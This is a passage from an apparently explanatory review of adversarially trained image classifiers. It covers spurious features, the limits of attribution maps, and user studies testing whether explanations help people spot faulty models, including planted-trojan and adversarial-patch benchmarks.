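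The measurement used 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and none of the photographs showed the class object. Each network's score in the table is the share of comparisons in which it gives a real member of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives one of these photographs.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used to find the features | 57.4% | 0.630 |
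| Robust ResNet50 used by Singla and Feizi | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ViT-B, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The first network scored low partly because the researchers used its own components to rank the candidate photographs. They also required at least two of their four networks to predict the class, so every photograph fooled at least one standard network. The second robust network was not used in the selection and scored nearly as low, though its low accuracy may be part of the reason. VOLO-D5 was not used either, and it still ranked the photograph without the object higher in about 12% of comparisons.

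Features found in a robust model can therefore mislead standard models too. The researchers avoided the main problem with borrowed explanations by using the robust network to form a hypothesis that feeders might matter, then testing it on each of the other networks with new photographs.

### Evidence missing from the explanation

An explanation may show only features that belong to the object and still leave out something the model uses. In the Gaussian example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 leaves each faint pixel with a weight of 0.01, about one-hundredth of the object's. The faint pixels look black on a map scaled to its brightest point, but together they contribute 11% of the average score for the correct class.

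The robust CIFAR-10 model of Ilyas and colleagues switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about a fifth of the test images when they were changed in ways that people would hardly notice and that were no larger than the changes it was trained to resist. A picture of the model's recognisable features wouldn't fully explain those decisions.

The omission is more serious when the explanation comes from one model and the label from another. Mouton and colleagues show maps for a scan of a right kidney. The robust model's map concentrates on the anatomy around the kidney, while the standard model's map looks almost like noise. A radiologist would find the robust model's map easier to accept as the reason for either model's answer. But that map would omit the non-robust features, and discouraging the use of these features lowered accuracy on the unaltered medical test sets by 2% to 12%.

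### How the norm and the budget decide what is robust

The Gaussian example shows how much can depend on the norm and budget researchers choose. The table gives the best weights for several adversaries and each classifier's accuracy before and after the background reverses.

| Adversary in training | Object | Background | Each faint pixel | Original accuracy | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
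| None, or $\ell_2$ with any budget | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94.8% | 79.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 90.0% | 61.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, ε = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $\ell_1$, ε = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94.7% | 77.9% |

An $\ell_1$ adversary can use its whole budget on one component, so the damage depends on the largest weight. The best defence is to lower that weight, which here makes the background as important as the object. A large $\ell_\infty$ budget removes the background altogether, but only because the background's signal is weaker than the object's. If the background's mean were 1.2, a budget of 1.0 would remove the object and keep the background. The resulting classifier would be 88.5% accurate before the reversal and 11.5% accurate after it, and its map would show a single clean spot on the background.

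Moayeri and colleagues studied a different case, in which the spurious features add nothing once the model knows the core ones. They used linear regression with Gaussian data, where the best standard model gives the spurious features no weight. If $\sigma_\theta$ is the root mean squared error of the model with weights $\theta$, they prove that the adversarial loss is

$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

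The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ can make a redundant feature worth using. Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 0.5 on each, and its predictions will be nearly the same. Splitting the weight reduces the damage from an $\ell_1$ adversary by half and from an $\ell_2$ adversary by 29%, because the adversary has to attack two features. It doesn't reduce the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, who can change both features by the full budget at the same time.

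The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale than the core feature. If the copy's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one-third on the copy gives the same output as a weight of one on the core feature. The $\ell_\infty$ adversary then does only a third as much damage, so training favors dropping the core feature. In simulations by Moayeri and colleagues, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training increased reliance on spurious features as the budget grew, but $\ell_\infty$ training did so only when those features had a larger scale.

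This agrees with the stronger effect of $\ell_2$ training on the ResNets. It is also consistent with the table, where $\ell_2$ training changes nothing, because that background carries information of its own and the standard classifier already uses it. The researchers' theory doesn't explain some cases they found in a wider ResNet, where $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Soft thresholding might explain these cases if the background signal in those images was weaker than the object's, but nobody has tested this. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which isn't true of a colour cast or the lighting.

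### Robust features that people cannot recognise

In data other than photographs, a robust feature may not match anything that people can recognise. Suppose a diagnosis depends on 30 independent laboratory values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. The sum of the values is a robust feature for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, and a classifier that uses it is 95.0% accurate on clean data and 86.3% accurate under attack. Its attribution map gives all 30 values the same score, and a doctor who reads the whole list may not recognise anything in it that explains the diagnosis.

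In text, people can read the words that an explanation highlights, but the model's robustness may have little to do with words. Elimadi's robust version of GPT-2 learned to resist changes to token vectors, and a changed vector need not correspond to any word. Robustness to such changes does not guarantee that the model uses the meaning of the text. Spurious features can also be ordinary words. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models wrongly rely on pronouns and proper nouns, which can bias decisions about jobs and loans.

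Some visual features are also hard to show. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race. The CIFAR-10 tint is a simple example, since a map of a classifier that used only the average colour would give every pixel of a channel the same score. These arguments rest on definitions and examples, because the studies that ask people to recognise robust features have mostly used photographs.

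### When seeing a spurious feature helps

A picture of a bird feeder reveals that the network uses the feeder. A person who knows that feeders occur without hummingbirds can then distrust the label, so someone who defends robust explanations can count the picture as a success. But a person who takes the feeder for good evidence will trust the label more after seeing the picture.

In the Gaussian example, a user who knew that the background was unreliable could remove it from the robust classifier's score, leaving only the object. Accuracy would then be 84.1% both before and after the reversal, which is 6 points worse than the full classifier before it and 22 points better after it. The user therefore has to know where the correlation holds, as well as that the feature is spurious. Removing the background from the standard classifier's score would give 92.1% accuracy in both cases, because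 the faint pixels would still help.

This kind of knowledge is easier to get for some features than for others. Singla and colleagues mention a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to identify hospital systems, for instance from a metal token on the scan. The token is large and bright enough that it could well be a robust feature, and a radiologist who saw it highlighted would know that it isn't a sign of disease. Their example of a burning match is less clear, because the flame isn't part of the matchstick and may hide it, but may still be good evidence that one is there.

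Methods that repair a model depend on the same knowledge. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of components that people had labelled as spurious. This raised the robust network's score on their photographs from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For ConvNeXt-L, they had to estimate the matching directions from the training images, and the score rose only from 0.803 to 0.819.

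Singla and colleagues instead trained new networks using the labelled core regions. Adding noise outside these regions and penalising the gradient there raised accuracy on images with corrupted backgrounds from 52.0% to 63.9%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. The gradient penalty alone raised it only to 54.4%, so darkening the background in the gradient map reduced the networks' dependence on the background much less than the two methods did together.

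A gradient penalty can fail because a network may use a pixel even where its gradient is zero, like the one-pixel classifier with the score $\max(-1, \min(1, 5x))$. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find near each training example:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

Here $m$ is a mask that marks the irrelevant parts of the input, and $\xi$ changes only those parts. A penalty on the gradient at $x = 1$ would have no effect on the one-pixel classifier, but a search with a budget above 0.8 would reach the slope and show that the pixel matters. The researchers report an average gain of 6 points in accuracy over earlier methods. Someone has to supply the masks, though the researchers say that masks for a fifth of the training examples can be enough.

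In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) try to identify spurious features without human labels. They call a feature spurious if its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image, if its gradient is very large, or if it isn't also important to a reference network. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but all three tests could miss a steady background. In the Gaussian example, the background's gradient never varies and is smaller than the object's, and the background would also be important to the standard classifier, used as the reference.

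The Mechanical Turk workers had a definition of the class and several photographs for each feature, and were asked directly whether the feature belonged to the object. Someone checking a single decision usually has one map and is not asked that question, and may not notice a spurious feature without being told to look for it.

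## Whether people can use these explanations to catch errors

Researchers have tested explanations on people in three ways. In a rating test, participants say how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems. In a prediction test, they use the explanation to work out what the model, or some part of it, will do with a new input. In a fault-finding test, they have to notice that an answer is wrong or that the model has a defect. Ratings measure only plausibility. Prediction and fault-finding tests can show whether an explanation lets a person check a model, because participants can get the answers wrong. Fault-finding requires more than prediction, since someone might correctly predict that a network will label any image of a lake "duck" without realising that this is a fault.

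### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 students rated plain gradient maps from a standard model, a robust model and a robust model with the smoothing block, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each student saw 60 maps in random order, made from 20 images of clothing and everyday objects, without knowing which model had produced which map. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and chose the most comprehensible one. The table shows their answers and the models' accuracy on clean images.

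| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students often described the standard model's maps as "too noisy" and the robust model's as "sharper but incomplete". A signed-rank test on 65 people can't produce p-values as small as the reported 10⁻⁴⁰, so the analysis must have treated each student's many ratings as independent. The gap of about one point between the standard and robust models would probably remain statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for this, but the gap of 0.06 in trust between the two robust models might not.

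The students trusted the robust models more, although these models make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. The students could not have known this, and nobody asked them to say which classifications were wrong. The paper doesn't compare their ratings of right and wrong classifications, so trust may have risen equally for both.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a user accepts or rejects each answer. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the chance that the user accepts a right answer, and $b$ the chance that the user accepts a wrong one. The share of all answers that the user accepts is

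$$T = qa + (1-q)\,b$$

and the share of all answers that are wrong and get past the user is $(1-q)\,b$. An explanation helps with checking if it widens the gap between $a$ and $b$. Average trust resembles $T$, which can rise while the gap stays the same.

Suppose users of the standard model accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while users of the robust model accept 80% and 60%. At the models' CIFAR-10 accuracies, trust, measured as the share of all answers accepted, would be 58% for the standard model and 76% for the robust one. The robust model's users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap is 20 points in both cases, but they would accept 11.7 errors per 100 images instead of 3.6.

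### Predicting what a unit responds to

One large prediction test did include a robust network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) studied how well people understand individual units, meaning the channels or neurons inside a network. It covered 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine ImageNet models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers gave over 130,000 answers.

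In each trial, a worker saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Depending on the condition, these were photographs from the dataset or synthetic pictures made by feature visualisation. The worker then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers excluded workers who failed attention checks.

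With synthetic pictures, people understood the robust ResNet-50 significantly better than the standard one or any other model in that condition except GoogLeNet, a much older network. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that robust networks give more recognisable visualisations, and this experiment confirms that the pictures are also more useful.

Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic pictures, even for the robust network. With training photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant differences between them, including between the standard and robust networks. Robust training therefore seems to make synthetic pictures of a unit more helpful without making the unit itself much easier to understand.

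The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet. People did much worse when the photographs had less extreme activations. Decisions can depend on moderate activations, as with the "stripes" entry, and people predict those badly.

Even someone who can predict a unit's activation may not be able to predict the classifier's decision, which depends on many units and their weights. The workers who predicted the outputs of sparse read-outs came closer to predicting decisions, but that experiment did not test the effect of robust training.

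### Cues that the user does not suspect

People can't look for a fault they haven't thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis. The network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, but the engineer has no reason to suspect this.

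To create such faults, they added an artificial cue (a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same cue to images that the trained network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if this changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

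In the user study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants got a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. They saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad maps.
- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as floppy ears, that a user defines with example images.
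- The training images that had the most influence on the prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Because the researchers knew which models were faulty, these ratings test whether participants could spot the faulty ones. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
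|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had received no warning, and that only TCAV led people with a warning to reject the spurious model. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same, so those who saw the explanations may have noticed something. But their median rating for the spurious model was 3, the middle of the scale, which would not reliably keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to show how many people found the cue.

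TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already defined. An engineer who never thinks of the hospital tag won't collect the images needed to test for it.

The maps may explain why a warning didn't help people with SmoothGrad. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps from the spurious networks scored 0.76, and maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73. A person who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns very little about whether the network uses it. With the blurred background, the spurious networks' maps scored only 0.30, so they hardly showed the cue.

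None of these networks had adversarial training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of their results, since Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of standard networks often mark the wrong pixels. Robust networks might well produce fewer false alarms, as they did on BlockMNIST. But they could also rely on a hospital tag, and the engineer still could not learn from a more accurate map that the tag is irrelevant to arthritis.

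*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes an automatic score for how well different types of explanation reveal unknown spurious cues, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but only a test with people can show whether they would notice it.

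Earlier studies give reasons for doubt. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that attribution maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output for new images. In 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to find the mistakes of linear models that predicted house prices. Participants found this hard even though they could see the coefficients, which describe a linear model exactly. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful and use quantities that people understand without helping them catch mistakes.

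### From a picture to a prediction about real objects

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to fool the network. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) produced patches that change a classifier's answer and contain things people can describe. "Robust" in the title refers to the patches, which work on many photographs and in many positions. The main target was a ResNet50 with standard training.

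Instead of changing pixels directly, the method changes the internal activations of an image generator, so that the patch tends to contain shapes and objects. It searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\mathrm{targ}}\big) + R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ inserts the generated patch into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a change of angle. $C$ is the classifier, $L$ is its loss for the target class $y_{\mathrm{targ}}$, and $R$ penalises fine, noisy patterns. The search averages over photographs, transformations and locations, so it can't exploit the details of a single image.

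A recognisable patch could still fool the network through a faint pattern hidden in it, and the same doubt applies to counterfactuals made by cone projection. The researchers therefore tested their interpretations with natural objects. Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies tended to contain coloured balls, so the researchers guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55%, and after the change it gave "fly" 97%. A photograph of a traffic light can't contain the patch's hidden pattern, so this is good evidence that coloured circles affect how the network classifies pictures of bees.

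It is weaker evidence that the method helps people in general. The researchers interpreted the patches themselves, and for most of the attacks they tried up to ten natural images. They then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted image had worked best. A comparison with objects chosen without looking at the patches would show how much the patches contributed. Pasting in natural images at random seems to work rarely. When the researchers used photographs of the target class as patches, the average probability of that class was only 0.0024, though that average covers all kinds of source photograph, not just similar classes such as bees and flies. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept.

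### Finding planted faults

A later benchmark tested this method and others on outside participants. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a fault that someone trains into a network on purpose, so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. There were four of each of these kinds:

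- **Patch:** a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases.
- **Style:** a texture applied to the whole image, such as wood grain or elephant skin.
- **Natural feature:** an object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

The faults were hard to notice from ordinary test results, because accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 points.

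The researchers first used an automatic test to measure how well 16 attribution methods marked the location of a patch trigger in images that contained one. Even under these favourable conditions, most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The human test covered nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers without needing an image that contains one. For each trojan, participants saw ten of these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

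No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. If people who didn't know the answer guessed at random, 50% right answers would mean that only about 43% had identified the trigger. The methods that did best on average were the feature-level patches, a visualisation of the output for the target class, and a search for natural images that resemble the patches. The combined set did slightly, but not significantly, better than any single method. Visualising units inside the network was less helpful than visualising the output, and no method revealed the style trojans reliably.

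In some ways, this task is easier than finding a real fault. The pictures were already made to target the faulty class, and the list always included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations. But an engineer who suspects a fork can add forks to some photographs and check how the network's output changes, which the participants couldn't do.

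The benchmark doesn't include a robust version of the network. Several of its methods are forms of feature visualisation, and in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found these pictures more useful when the network was robust. Planting the same trojans in a standard and a robust network would show whether that advantage extends to finding faults.

### An experiment that compares the models

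None of these studies had people look for errors in both a standard and a robust model. Such an experiment would need two networks with the same architecture and training data, and a known mix of sound, wrong and badly grounded decisions. Researchers could create the badly grounded decisions by planting a cue, and identify them by checking that the label changes when the cue is removed. Medical scans would work better than photographs of dogs, because people can easily check a dog's label by eye.

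For each network, one group of participants would see the image and the label, and another group would also see the explanation. Nobody would hear about the cue in advance. If $a$ is now the share of sound decisions that people accept and $b$ the share of faulty ones, the benefit of the explanation is

$$G = (a_{\mathrm{with}} - b_{\mathrm{with}}) - (a_{\mathrm{without}} - b_{\mathrm{without}})$$

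and the researchers would compare $G$ for the robust network with $G$ for the standard one. The groups without explanations are essential, because the two networks make different mistakes and one network's mistakes may be easier to see by eye.

Two more conditions would make the results easier to interpret. One group could use a standard network with the same accuracy as the robust one, perhaps because its training was stopped early. This would help separate the effect of robust features from that of lower accuracy. Another group could see similar training images instead of a map. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps were no more effective than such images, so a robust model's map should have to outperform them.

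The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a ten-point difference between the two networks in how much the explanation reduces acceptance of faulty decisions. They would need about 780 judgements of faulty decisions from each of four groups, two per network. If every participant judged 20, that would take about 40 people per group, or 160 in all. But judgements by the same person tend to be similar, and if the correlation between them were 0.1, the total would rise to around 460 people, less than half the number who took part in the planted-fault surveys.

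Even a clear advantage in $G$ might not justify using the robust model. On CIFAR-10, the robust model in the rating study makes 19.5 errors per 100 clean images, and the standard one makes 9.1. If users accept 60% of the standard model's wrong answers, they would have to accept no more than 28% of the robust model's to avoid accepting more errors overall.
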